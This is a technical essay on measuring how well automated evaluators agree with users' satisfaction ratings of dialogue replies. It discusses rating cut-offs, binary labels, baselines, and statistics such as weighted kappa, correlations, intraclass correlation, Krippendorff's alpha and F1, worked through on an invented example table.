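In MultiWOZ, 11,141 of the 12,553 ratings are 3s. A program that labels every turn satisfied would be right 94.1% of the time if satisfied begins at 3, and 5.4% of the time if it begins at 4. These figures don't show how satisfied people generally are with dialogue systems, because Sun and colleagues first used an emotion classifier to remove conversations that showed no negative emotion.

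How a team combines several annotators' ratings can matter almost as much as the cut-off. By the published counts, 5.9% of the MultiWOZ ratings are below 3. Deng and colleagues, who also called ratings below 3 dissatisfied, reported 27% as dissatisfied. They left out some of the data, but that cannot explain the difference, because even all 737 low ratings would make up less than 8% of the 9,553 examples they kept.

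Averaging probably explains this. Suppose two annotators rate a turn 3 and another rates it 2. The majority rating is 3, so the turn is satisfied at cut-off 2/3, but the average is 2.67, so Deng and colleagues would call it dissatisfied. Ratings of 3, 3 and 4 average 3.33, so that turn would be satisfied. Because the data contain so many 3s, one dissenting annotator often decides the class. Bodigutla and colleagues also averaged three ratings, so their rule is stricter than "a 3 counts as satisfied" suggests. A team that averages ratings has to decide how to classify averages that fall between whole numbers.

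Such differences make published results hard to compare. Sun and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict the MultiWOZ ratings and reported an F1 of 0.22 for detecting dissatisfied turns. Deng and colleagues reused that implementation with their own labels and reported 0.50. The higher score is not evidence of progress, because the labels differed. The teams also split the data differently and trained for different sets of classes, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

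### What a 3 means to the rater

The wording of the scale should usually settle where the 3 belongs. Sun and colleagues call a 3 "Normal" and use it when the system understood the request and either met part of it or explained how to get it met. An assistant that answers a request for a restaurant by asking which cuisine the user prefers has not yet met the request, but it has done nothing wrong. Such turns are common in task dialogues, which probably explains why 3 is the most common rating. If 3s counted as dissatisfied, users would have been dissatisfied with about 95% of the MultiWOZ turns, which is hard to believe even of conversations chosen for negative emotion.

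For Wang and colleagues, a 3 means that the reply offered some inspiration but too little detail. Their participants wanted a plan they could use, so a reply that earned a 3 had fallen short. The researchers also treated a 3 as a sign of dissatisfaction, since they asked anyone who gave a 3 or lower for the main reason they were dissatisfied. Cut-off 3/4 therefore fits this scale as well as cut-off 2/3 fits the other. However, participants who noticed that a 3 led to an extra question may have given a 4 to avoid it.

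Sometimes the scale's wording doesn't make clear whether the midpoint counts as satisfied. When Bodigutla and colleagues asked users to rate whole dialogues, they described a 3 as "Moderately Satisfied (or Slightly dissatisfied)". A user who chose 3 could have meant either, and no cut-off can separate the two groups. A team still designing its questionnaire can avoid this by giving the midpoint a description that is clearly satisfied or clearly dissatisfied.

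There is some evidence that, on the scale used by Sun and colleagues, the line below the midpoint is easier to see in the text than the line above it. The best model in the study by Deng and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.58 for dissatisfied turns on MultiWOZ, 0.50 for neutral ones and 0.44 for satisfied ones. The dissatisfied class scored highest even though it was the smallest, and rare classes usually get lower F1 scores. A failure, such as a booking that did not go through, is probably easier to spot in a transcript than the difference between an adequate reply and a good one.

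### Matching the cut-off to the use

If the wording of the scale doesn't settle the cut-off, the choice depends on what the team will do with the labels. Suppose engineers want to read the failures and fix them. In the invented table, a cut-off of 2/3 leaves them 30 turns to read, all rated 1 or 2. A cut-off of 3/4 leaves them 80, of which 50 are rated 3. If they have little time to read, the shorter list is better. If missing a problem would do serious harm, the longer list is better, because many users who get a partial answer never complain outright. Wang and colleagues consider missed dissatisfied turns particularly harmful in personalised evaluation, which is consistent with their higher cut-off.

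The case for cut-off 3/4 is stronger when a team wants to certify good service. In the invented table, 94% of the turns count as satisfied at cut-off 2/3 and 84% at cut-off 3/4. The difference is the 10% of turns that users rated 3 when they could have given a 4 or 5. A company that tells customers "94% of our users are satisfied" is counting those users as satisfied.

A reasonable default is to count a 3 on the side that makes the team's claim harder to establish. A 3 should not count as satisfied when the team claims that users are satisfied, or as dissatisfied when it claims that a reply failed, for instance because it will withdraw a feature over that failure. One organisation may therefore need both cut-offs for the same ratings, with satisfied beginning at 4 for the first claim and at 3 for the second.

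A cut-off between 4 and 5 is worth considering when nearly every reply earns at least a 4. The share of 4s and 5s can then hardly rise further, and the useful distinction is between acceptable and excellent replies. Calling ratings of 4 and below "dissatisfied" would be misleading, though, since a 4 means "satisfied" on most scales.

### Cut-offs that differ by user

People use the scale differently. One user may give a 5 to nearly everything and a 4 when disappointed, while another gives a 3 to any reply that isn't exceptional. A single cut-off between 3 and 4 would count all of the first user's ratings as satisfied and nearly all of the second's as dissatisfied. A team could correct for this by placing the cut-off between 4 and 5 for the generous user and between 2 and 3 for the strict one.

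High ratings may come from a generous rater or from a user whom the assistant serves well, and the ratings alone don't show which. If the team labels the lowest sixth of each user's ratings dissatisfied, every user has the same rate of dissatisfaction, which hides any real difference in how well the assistant serves them. There is also little data for each user, and none for new users. The participants recruited by Wang and colleagues gave about 70 ratings each, of which only 11 on average were 3 or lower.

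Wang and colleagues keep the cut-off between 3 and 4 for everyone and personalize the evaluator instead. For each user, a language model compares earlier replies rated 3 with those rated 4 and describes what makes a reply acceptable to that person. It then compares 4s with 5s to describe what makes a reply excellent. The evaluator first checks a new reply against the description of an acceptable one. If the reply falls short, the evaluator scores it from 1 to 3 by the severity of the defect. Otherwise, it uses the description of an excellent reply to choose between 4 and 5.

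This arrangement seems better for validation because the reference labels mean the same thing for all users and the evaluator scores better if it learns their habits. A team that still suspects large differences in how users apply the scale could also ask each user for the lowest score they would give a reply they were happy with.

### Leaving out the 3s and the ties

Some teams drop the midpoint and compare only the clear cases. In the invented table, this removes the 50 turns that users rated 3 and leaves 30 dissatisfied and 420 satisfied turns. The evaluator's scores and its own cut-off at 3/4 stay the same.

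| | All 500 turns | Without the turns users rated 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied turns the evaluator caught (recall) | 38 of 80 (47.5%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Correct labels overall (accuracy) | 428 of 500 (85.6%) | 410 of 450 (91.1%) |
| Flagged turns that were truly dissatisfied (precision) | 38 of 68 (56%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |

Recall and accuracy rise because 32 of the evaluator's 42 misses were turns users had rated 3. Precision falls because the 18 turns rated 3 that the evaluator had caught no longer count, while all 30 false alarms remain. Reporting only the first two rows would make the evaluator seem much better.

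The larger problem is that nobody knows in advance which turns a user would rate 3. After deployment, the evaluator will have to label those turns too, and the figures for clear cases don't show how well it does so. But the team can set aside the turns that the evaluator itself scores 3, because those scores will still be available after deployment. In the invented table, the team could send those 48 turns to a person and let the evaluator label the rest, as long as the team reports how many it sent.

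Ties in paired comparisons have a similar effect. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, annotators and LLM judges chose the more satisfying of two dialogues or called a tie. Annotators agreed with the judges on 59.0% of all 175 pairs, but on 76.3% of those with a clear winner. Agreement between annotators rose slightly more, from 47.4% to 65.1%.

Part of such a rise is automatic, because a guess is more likely to be right with two options than with three. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also rose from 0.34 to 0.53 between annotators and judges, so the judges did match people better on the clear cases. The researchers report both sets of figures, which lets readers see how much of the disagreement involves ties.

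### Asking for a yes or a no

A team could also skip the scale and ask raters directly whether the user was satisfied. In *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, Abolghasemi (2026) argues that binary labels leave less room for annotators' subjectivity and that many teams only want to find the dissatisfied cases. Bodigutla and colleagues had instead preferred five points because they wanted annotators to be able to express their own view of how far a response had succeeded or failed.

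Abolghasemi's annotators followed the guidelines from Sun and colleagues but chose between two labels instead of five. Two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 on MultiWOZ and 0.86 on SGD. Sun and colleagues had reported 0.574 for their five-point ratings, using Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two raters. These figures don't establish that the binary question raised agreement, because almost everything else differed as well.

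Most importantly, the dialogues were not the same. Abolghasemi wanted more dissatisfied examples for testing evaluators, and so had GPT-4 rewrite the last system reply in each dialogue to reverse the user's satisfaction. The annotators rated these versions mixed with real dialogues. A reply written to fail, or to succeed, is probably easier to judge than an ordinary one. (The rewriting did not always work. On MultiWOZ, it reversed the label in only 64% of cases.)

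The new dialogues also contained far more dissatisfied cases, and kappa tends to be higher when the two labels are about equally common. Five-point ratings also give annotators more ways to disagree. A 4 against a 5 counts as a disagreement, but it would disappear if "satisfied" began at 4 or lower. However, Sun and colleagues removed annotators who were inconsistent with the rest, which should have raised their figure.

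For a controlled comparison, the team would randomly assign annotators to one of the two questions and have both groups rate the same turns. The team would then convert the five-point ratings to two labels and calculate kappa for each group on those labels.

A binary question still requires a choice of cut-off, which is made in the instructions. The prompt that Abolghasemi gave to language models defines "Satisfied" as meeting the request "partially" or "fully", or explaining how it can be met, which amounts to cut-off 2/3. If the instructions define neither label, each rater applies their own cut-off, and the team never learns what it was.

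A team that collects five-point ratings can choose the cut-off later, which it can't do with yes-or-no answers. It may be best to ask a sample of users for both a rating and a yes-or-no answer. If most users who give a 3 also say they were not satisfied, that is direct evidence for putting the cut-off between 3 and 4.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are an easy way to get binary labels from users, but users choose when to press them. Lin and colleagues compared a week of thumb feedback on Bing Copilot with the gratitude and complaints that users typed. Positive feedback came more through the buttons and negative feedback more through the text. For a product like this, a base rate of dissatisfaction calculated from thumbs alone would probably be too low.

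### Labelling satisfaction and dissatisfaction separately

Satisfaction and dissatisfaction can be measured separately rather than as two ends of one scale. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to check WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, praise or having learned something, and nine signs of dissatisfaction, such as asking for a revision or pointing out a factual error. An utterance can show signs of one, both or neither.

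Of 628,467 utterances, the model marked 8,186 as satisfied and 27,711 as dissatisfied, less than 6% in total, and left the rest unmarked. This suits the researchers' purpose of finding explicit feedback for training other models, but it is much less suitable for estimating satisfaction rates, because most users say nothing about how they feel. The dissatisfaction rate is 4.4% if every unmarked utterance counts as satisfied, and about 77% if only the marked ones count. Neither figure is a sensible estimate of how many people were dissatisfied.

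Separate labels for satisfaction and dissatisfaction show that an evaluator can be better at identifying one than the other. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators at a kappa of 0.69 on satisfaction and 0.50 on dissatisfaction, a difference that a single satisfied-or-dissatisfied label would have hidden. A team that uses separate labels as its reference should also collect some ratings from users who gave no sign either way, since they are the large majority.

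### Fixing the cut-off in advance

A team should choose the cut-off for the human ratings before it sees any evaluator results, justify it from the wording of the scale and the intended use, and report the neighbouring cut-offs too. It may look at how the human ratings in the tuning set are distributed, which will show whether one class would be almost empty. It should not look at how the evaluator performs at each cut-off, because the results can differ enough to support almost any conclusion. The invented table gives the following figures when the same cut-off applies to the human ratings and the evaluator's scores. (The evaluator can have a cut-off of its own, which a team may tune later without changing the reference labels.)

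| Cut-off | Base rate | Accuracy | False-satisfied rate | False-dissatisfied rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 6% | 94.8% | 60% | 1.7% |
| 3/4 | 16% | 85.6% | 52.5% | 7.1% |
| 4/5 | 50% | 70.0% | 28% | 32% |

The choice of cut-off can make this evaluator look better than it is. Its accuracy is 94.8% at cut-off 2/3, but labelling every turn satisfied would achieve 94%. The false-satisfied rate of only 28% at cut-off 4/5 could be quoted to show that the evaluator rarely misses a dissatisfied user, but most of the users counted as dissatisfied at that cut-off gave a 4.

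The neighbouring rows are most useful when a team is choosing between evaluators. If one evaluator does better at all three cut-offs, a disagreement about what a 3 means won't change the decision. If their ranking changes between 2/3 and 3/4, the evaluators differ mainly in how they treat middling replies, and the team should read some of the turns that users rated 3 before choosing.

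## Measuring agreement on the full scale

Statistics for the full scale take into account how far apart each pair of scores is, which a comparison of labels at a single cut-off does not. Some express the gaps in points, some measure whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together, and others compare the gaps with those expected by chance.

### Average error in points

Mean absolute error is the average gap between the evaluator's score and the human rating, regardless of direction. In the invented table, the gap is one point on 185 turns, two points on 28 and three points on 5:

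mean absolute error = (185 × 1 + 28 × 2 + 5 × 3) / 500 = 256 / 500 = 0.512

Root mean squared error squares each gap before averaging and then takes the square root:

root mean squared error = √((185 × 1 + 28 × 4 + 5 × 9) / 500) = √0.684 = 0.827

Squaring gives large errors more influence. The 33 turns with a gap of two or three points account for 28% of total absolute error but 46% of total squared error. Squared error therefore suits a team that would rather have several slightly wrong scores than one badly wrong score.

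Both figures are hard to judge without a baseline. A program that gave every turn a 4 would have a mean absolute error of 0.74, and no other constant score would do better. The evaluator's 0.512 is about 31% lower. Its error also varies with the user's rating. It is off by an average of 0.36 points on turns that users rated 5 and 1.3 points on turns they rated 1, but there are 25 times as many turns rated 5, so they dominate the overall average.

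An evaluator's average error can fall without the evaluator getting better at telling good replies from bad ones. Wang and colleagues tested several prompts on 584 whole conversations from User Reported Scenarios (URS), a collection of real conversations contributed by users. Calibrating a simple prompt reduced its mean absolute error from 1.05 to 0.79. But its correlation with the users' ratings rose only from 0.159 to 0.162, and its F1 for detecting dissatisfied users fell from 0.52 to 0.34.

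### Pearson's correlation

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is the covariance of the two sets divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is positive when the two scores tend to be above their respective averages together and below them together. In the invented table, the covariance is 0.4390 and the standard deviations are 0.9340 for the users and 0.8297 for the evaluator, so the correlation is 0.4390 / 0.7749, or 0.567.

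A correlation of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line, whatever its slope or position. An evaluator would have a perfect correlation if it always scored one point below the user, or if it evenly compressed the whole human scale into the range from 4 to 5. This is acceptable if a team only wants to rank replies, but it is a serious weakness if the team will read a 4 as "satisfied".

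### Rank correlations with many ties

Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation calculated on the ranks of the scores. Turns with the same score each get the average of the ranks they occupy. In the invented table, Spearman's correlation is 0.487, lower than Pearson's 0.567.

The difference arises because most ratings are near the top of the scale. The 250 turns that users rated 5 share rank 375.5, and the 170 turns rated 4 share rank 165.5, so the one-point gap between them becomes 210 ranks. The two-point gap between a 1 and a 3 becomes only 50 ranks. When most ratings are high, Spearman's correlation depends mainly on how well the evaluator separates 4s from 5s, and hardly at all on how well it separates 1s from 3s.

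Kendall's correlation compares turns in pairs. A pair is concordant if the user and the evaluator put the two turns in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. The 500 turns form 124,750 pairs, of which 43,746 are concordant and 8,964 discordant. In the other 72,040 pairs (58% of the total), the user, the evaluator or both gave the two turns the same score.

How to treat those ties matters a great deal. The version called tau-b divides by the number of pairs that each side managed to separate:

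tau-b = (concordant − discordant) / √(pairs the users separated × pairs the evaluator separated)

Tau-b is 34,782 / √(77,800 × 76,480), or 0.451. Dividing by all the pairs instead (tau-a) gives 0.279, and leaving out every tied pair (Goodman and Kruskal's gamma) gives 0.660. Tau-b is the usual choice for five-point scores, but readers can't be sure which version a report used if it only mentions "Kendall's tau".

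On yes-or-no labels, Pearson's correlation, Spearman's correlation and tau-b are always equal. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that this no longer holds for 1 to 5 scores, so the three can then provide different information. They still can't show whether the evaluator's scores are all too high or too low by the same amount, since adding a constant to every score leaves them unchanged.

### Weighted kappa

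Weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1968, gives partial credit for near misses. It assigns a penalty to every gap and compares the average penalty with what chance would produce:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed average penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty is the gap between the two ratings, so a two-point error is penalized twice as much as a one-point error, or four times as much with quadratic weights, which square the gap. The correction for chance assumes that the two sets of ratings are independent, as in ordinary kappa.

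For the invented table, the average linear penalty is 0.512, the same as the mean absolute error, and chance would produce 0.875. Linearly weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.512 / 0.875, or 0.415. The average quadratic penalty is 0.684 and chance would produce 1.562, so quadratically weighted kappa is 0.562. Unweighted kappa was 0.295. Kappa rises as the weights grow steeper, and the following counts show why.

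| Gap between the scores | Turns observed | Turns expected by chance | Observed as a share of expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 185 | 217.1 | 85% |
| 2 points | 28 | 62.5 | 45% |
| 3 points | 5 | 22.8 | 22% |
| 4 points | 0 | 6.8 | 0% |

The evaluator makes nearly as many one-point errors as chance would, but far fewer large ones. Quadratic weights count large errors most heavily, which is where this evaluator most improves on chance. An evaluator that is usually exact but occasionally gives a 5 to a reply rated 1 could score lower with quadratic weights than with linear ones.

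The choice of weights depends on how the scores will be used. Quadratic weights make sense if confusing a 4 with a 5 hardly matters and confusing a 2 with a 5 matters a lot, which is probably true of most uses of satisfaction scores. Linear weights penalize small errors more heavily. Linearly weighted kappa is also a weighted average of the binary kappas at the four possible cut-offs, which makes it easier to compare with results for labels.

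### What happens when every score moves down a point

Suppose a second evaluator scores every reply one point lower than the first. (This turns four scores of 1 into 0, which a real evaluator could not give, but keeping them makes the arithmetic simpler.) The second evaluator ranks the replies just as well as the first, but it gives a 4 to replies that the first gave a 5.

| Statistic | Original scores | Every score one point lower |
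|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.512 | 1.060 |
| Root mean squared error | 0.827 | 1.270 |
| Pearson's correlation | 0.567 | 0.567 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| Linearly weighted kappa | 0.415 | 0.159 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.562 | 0.353 |

The two evaluators look equally good by correlation alone, but at cut-off 3/4 the second would label 260 of the 500 turns dissatisfied, compared with 68 for the first. Calibration can correct this shift, but a team that checks only correlations would miss it.

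Quadratically weighted kappa falls because of the difference between the averages, as an equivalent formula makes clear:

quadratically weighted kappa = 2 × covariance / (human variance + evaluator variance + (difference between the averages)²)

If both sets of ratings have the same average and the same spread, this statistic equals Pearson's correlation. Any difference in average or spread makes it closer to zero than Pearson's. In the original table, the averages are 4.26 and 4.30 and the spreads are similar, so the two statistics are nearly equal.

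Pearson correlation and quadratically weighted kappa can also differ widely in practice. Wang and colleagues tested a method that showed a language model some replies the user had rated earlier and asked it to score a new one. Its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.136 with the users' ratings but a weighted kappa of only 0.028. A plain judge prompt with no examples had a correlation of 0.187 and a kappa of 0.175. The first method detected almost no dissatisfied turns, so it probably gave nearly every reply a high score, which would leave too little spread for a good kappa.

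### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation asks how much of the variation in all the scores comes from real differences between the replies. It treats each score as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the reply, an effect of the rater and a leftover error. For absolute agreement it is

intraclass correlation = reply variance / (reply variance + rater variance + error variance)

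A rater who is consistently harsh adds to the rater variance and so lowers the result. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, prefer it to Pearson's correlation for this reason. They estimate it from the mean squares of an analysis of variance, which measure the variation between replies (MSI), between raters (MSR) and in what remains (MSE). For n replies and k raters, the version for a single rater is

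(MSI − MSE) / (MSI + (k − 1) × MSE + k × (MSR − MSE) / n)

Treating the users as one rater and the evaluator as the other gives mean squares of 1.222, 0.324 and 0.342 for the invented table. The intraclass correlation is therefore 0.880 / 1.564 = 0.563.

That is almost the same as the quadratically weighted kappa of 0.562. Joseph Fleiss and Jacob Cohen showed in 1973 that the two measures are equivalent apart from a small term that shrinks as the number of rated items grows. With 500 turns, they differ by about 0.0005. Reporting both adds nothing, and readers can compare a study that used one with a study that used the other.

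Two other versions of the intraclass correlation would mislead here. The "consistency" version leaves out the rater variance, so it stays at 0.563 when every evaluator score drops by a point, while the absolute version falls to 0.353. The "average measures" version gives 0.720 for the original table, but it estimates the reliability of the user's rating and the evaluator's score averaged together, and nobody intends to use that average.

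### Krippendorff's alpha for several raters

Weighted kappa in its basic form compares two raters. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, even if each person rated only some of the replies. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The analyst chooses how to measure the distance between two scores. *Nominal* distance treats all differences alike, *interval* distance squares the gap in points, and *ordinal* distance depends on how many ratings lie between the two scores.

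The choice changes the result. The textbook section *Krippendorff’s Alpha* calculates alpha for four raters and 12 items and gets 0.815 with ordinal distance and 0.849 with interval distance. (Weighted kappa also has versions for three or more raters, which the handbook chapter *Agreement Coefficients for Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Data* describes.)

For the invented table, alpha with interval distance is 0.562, the same as quadratically weighted kappa. After the one-point shift, alpha falls to 0.205 and kappa to 0.353. Alpha calculates chance disagreement from all the scores pooled, as if the raters were interchangeable, whereas kappa uses each rater's own score frequencies. Alpha therefore penalizes an evaluator more for using the scale differently from people.

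Alpha is most useful for measuring how well the human raters agree with one another. A single alpha that includes the evaluator as one more rater is a poor test of the evaluator. With five people and one evaluator, 10 of the 15 pairs of raters contain only people, so a high alpha may mainly reflect human agreement. A better test is to calculate alpha for the people alone and then compare the evaluator with their average rating.

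### How the range of ratings changes the result

Correlations and kappas depend on the mix of replies as well as on the evaluator. Telling a terrible reply from an excellent one is easier than telling a good one from a very good one, so a sample with more extreme ratings produces higher agreement. The following figures use the invented table and change only the mix of human ratings, keeping the evaluator's behaviour at each rating the same.

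| Mix of human ratings | Mean absolute error | Pearson's correlation | Quadratically weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Equal numbers of 1s, 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Only 4s and 5s | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

In the balanced sample, the evaluator seems better by correlation and worse by average error. Both figures are correct, but neither shows how well the evaluator would do on ordinary traffic. A team that oversampled low ratings should apply its sampling weights before calculating these statistics.

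If assistants improve until low ratings disappear, as in the last row, the correlation falls to 0.31 even though the evaluator is no worse. A drop in correlation from one year to the next may therefore mean only that users have become more uniformly satisfied.

Contreras (2026) acknowledges this effect in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. People and LLM judges rated replies from 25 language models for traits such as caution and verbosity. The people rated 300 of the 2,500 replies, chosen so that low, middle and high judge scores were all well represented. Contreras warns that this selection widened the range of scores and that agreement on those replies is "subset-specific".

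For caution, the models' average human and judge ratings correlated at 0.78 when both covered the same 300 replies, and at 0.63 when the judges' averages covered all 2,500. For verbosity, the correlation was 0.53 in both cases. The wider range is one possible reason for the difference in the caution results. Another is that people and judges had read the same replies in the 0.78 comparison.

### Single replies and averages

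A correlation between averages is usually much higher than a correlation between single scores. Suppose differences between assistants account for 5% of the variation in both human and evaluator scores, and the humans and the evaluator agree perfectly on those differences. Among replies from the same assistant, their scores correlate at only 0.25. The correlation would then be 0.29 across all single replies, but 0.88 across assistants' averages of 100 replies each, because averaging cancels out most of the disagreement about single replies.

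The data from Contreras follow this pattern. Human and judge ratings correlated at 0.14 to 0.60 on single replies and at 0.38 to 0.78 on per-model averages, depending on the trait.

Studies of satisfaction show an even wider gap. For *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) collected the URS conversations and sorted them by six purposes, such as factual questions, advice and leisure. GPT-4 scored ten language models' answers to 1,024 of the users' questions. Separately, 420 participants rated their satisfaction with language models for each purpose on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-4's average scores and the average satisfaction ratings correlated at 0.95.

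That correlation is based on six points, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.99, so the relationship is probably real but its strength is uncertain. The participants rated their general experience rather than the answers that GPT-4 scored. The result suggests that GPT-4 gives lower scores to the kinds of request that users find less satisfying, but it does not test whether GPT-4 can identify a particular conversation that disappointed someone.

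The 2026 tests measured agreement on 584 single URS conversations, where the best evaluator reached a Pearson correlation of 0.28, a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.24 and a mean absolute error of 0.70. The two studies used different evaluators and compared them with different ratings, so the whole drop from 0.95 can't be attributed to averaging. Still, the 0.95 is not evidence that an evaluator's score for one conversation is trustworthy.

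Averaging reduces random errors but not systematic ones. In Contreras's study, the judges' average verbosity ratings for each model correlated at 0.87 with the length of its replies, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. A satisfaction evaluator that favoured long replies in the same way would overrate a long-winded assistant, however many conversations the team averaged.

Differences between users can also inflate a correlation across single turns, because an evaluator can raise the correlation by predicting which users rate generously. Wang and colleagues therefore define a centred version of their metrics, which subtracts each user's average rating from that user's ratings, and the evaluator's average score for that user from its scores. The remaining correlation comes from differences between replies to the same user.

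### Whether the grading scale matters

A team can ask an evaluator for scores on any numerical scale and convert them later, but the choice of scale may matter. Li and colleagues tested this with 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks that cover sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and open-ended questions. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored every item on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. The researchers then compared the students' average with the models' average.

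| Scale | Intraclass correlation between people and models | Mean absolute error as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Agreement was highest overall on the 0 to 5 scale, but with 150 items, its small lead over 0 to 100 could be chance. Agreement was highest on the 0 to 100 scale for sentence similarity and on the 0 to 10 scale for open-ended questions. The study weakly supports short scales, but it provides little evidence about a 1 to 5 satisfaction scale with whole numbers, since none of the benchmarks measured satisfaction.

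There is stronger evidence that converting between scales is risky. When the same model scored the same open-ended answers on all three scales, its scores had an average intraclass correlation of only 0.74, compared with about 0.95 for toxicity. If users rated from 1 to 5, the evaluator should use the same scale, with the same description of each point.

The results for single benchmarks also show why one statistic is not enough. On the 0 to 5 scale, the average error was almost the same for summaries (10.0% of the scale) and sentence similarity (10.2%), but the intraclass correlations were 0.58 and 0.91, respectively. Open-ended questions had the smallest error, 8.5%, and the lowest intraclass correlation, 0.52, probably because these items received similar scores, so the models could score close to the human average without distinguishing better answers from worse ones. Pooling all six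 benchmarks gave an intraclass correlation of 0.853, even though three were individually below 0.6, because the pooled items covered a wider range of scores.

### Which statistics to report together

For 1 to 5 satisfaction ratings, a good combination is quadratically weighted kappa, Pearson's correlation and mean absolute error. Kappa is the best single summary because it is high only when the evaluator's scores both follow the human ratings and are close to them. Pearson's correlation helps explain a low kappa. If the correlation is much higher than kappa, the evaluator's scores are shifted or have the wrong spread, and calibration may help. If both are low, shifting or rescaling the scores will not fix the problem.

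Mean absolute error expresses the disagreement in points and helps detect a kappa that is high only because the sample contains many extreme ratings. It should be reported with the error from always predicting the best constant score. For the invented table, the three figures are 0.562, 0.567 and 0.512, and the best constant score has an error of 0.74. The first two figures are nearly equal, so the evaluator uses the scale much as users do on average. Its errors are on individual turns, so adjusting all its scores in the same way would barely improve agreement.

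A report should name each statistic exactly, because "kappa" could mean 0.295, 0.415 or 0.562 for this one table, depending on the weights. *On the usefulness of interrater reliability coefficients* reports that 20 coefficients gave very different values when applied to the same four datasets. Rao and Callison-Burch also recommend stating the level at which agreement was calculated. A team that will use the evaluator both to flag single replies and to compare assistants should report agreement separately for single replies and for assistants' averages.

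## Measuring agreement on satisfied or dissatisfied labels

Once a cut-off has turned the scores into binary labels, every statistic for those labels combines some or all of four counts. At cut-off 3/4, the evaluator in the invented table labelled 38 dissatisfied turns and 390 satisfied turns correctly. It labelled 42 dissatisfied turns as satisfied and 30 satisfied turns as dissatisfied. The statistics differ mainly in which errors they emphasise and how much they depend on the base rate.

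### Rates from the four cells

The evaluator labels 68 turns dissatisfied, and the user was dissatisfied in 38 of them, a precision of 55.9%. It correctly labels 47.5% of all dissatisfied turns (its recall) and labels the other 52.5% satisfied (its false-satisfied rate). It labels 7.1% of satisfied turns dissatisfied (its false-dissatisfied rate).

Dissatisfied F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which simplifies to

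F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms) = 76 / 148 = 0.514

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two values. An evaluator with 100% precision and 10% recall would have an F1 of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.55.

F1 ignores the 390 turns that the evaluator correctly labeled satisfied, unless "satisfied" is the label to detect, in which case F1 is 780 / 852, or 0.915. Some researchers average the F1 scores for the two labels and report a "macro F1", here 0.715. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection*, points out that others use the same name for the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. The two versions give nearly the same value here, but they can differ by as much as 0.5. A report therefore has to state both the label and the formula.

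Balanced accuracy is the average of the evaluator's accuracy on each class, (47.5% + 92.9%) / 2 = 70.2%. It equals the accuracy the evaluator would have if dissatisfied and satisfied turns were equally common and its error rate on each class stayed the same.

### What a program scores without reading anything

Each of these figures is hard to interpret without a baseline. For accuracy, the baseline is the share of the more common label, which is 84% here. The evaluator's accuracy is 85.6%, so it labels only eight more turns in 500 correctly than always choosing the more common label would.

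The baseline for F1 is the score of a program that flags every turn. Its recall is 1 and its precision equals the base rate p, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). At a base rate of 16%, that is 0.32 / 1.16, or 0.276. This is the right baseline because *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that flagging everything gives the highest expected F1 available to a program that cannot tell one case from another.

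| Program | Accuracy | Dissatisfied F1 | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator in the invented table | 85.6% | 0.514 | 70.2% | 0.430 |
| Always "satisfied" | 84.0% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Always "dissatisfied" | 16.0% | 0.276 | 50% | 0 |

The evaluator is clearly better than both programs on the last three measures. If "satisfied" were the label to detect, the evaluator's F1 would be 0.915, barely better than the 0.913 from always answering "satisfied".

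About 16% of turns in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues are labeled dissatisfied, so flagging every reply would give an F1 of roughly 0.27. The method that reused a user's earlier scores had an F1 of 0.24, which is probably no better than flagging every reply, and the checklist judge, with 0.30, was only slightly better.

### Five correlations that are one number

Rao and Callison-Burch show that Pearson's correlation, Spearman's correlation, Kendall's tau-b, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are identical on binary labels, provided that people and the evaluator each use both labels at least once. Phi divides a difference of products by the square root of the four totals multiplied together:

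phi = (38 × 390 − 42 × 30) / √(80 × 420 × 68 × 432) = 13,560 / 31,417 = 0.432

Pearson's formula reduces to this when both variables are 0 or 1, and the Matthews coefficient is the same formula under another name.

Spearman's correlation gives all the satisfied turns one average rank and all the dissatisfied turns another. Replacing the labels with ranks only shifts and rescales the two values, so Spearman's correlation equals Pearson's.

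For tau-b, a concordant pair consists of one turn that both sides call dissatisfied and one that both call satisfied, which gives 38 × 390 = 14,820 pairs. A discordant pair consists of a miss and a false alarm, which gives 42 × 30 = 1,260 pairs. The difference, 13,560, is the numerator of phi. The users gave different labels to the two turns in 80 × 420 pairs, and the evaluator did so in 68 × 432. Phi's denominator is the square root of the product of these two counts.

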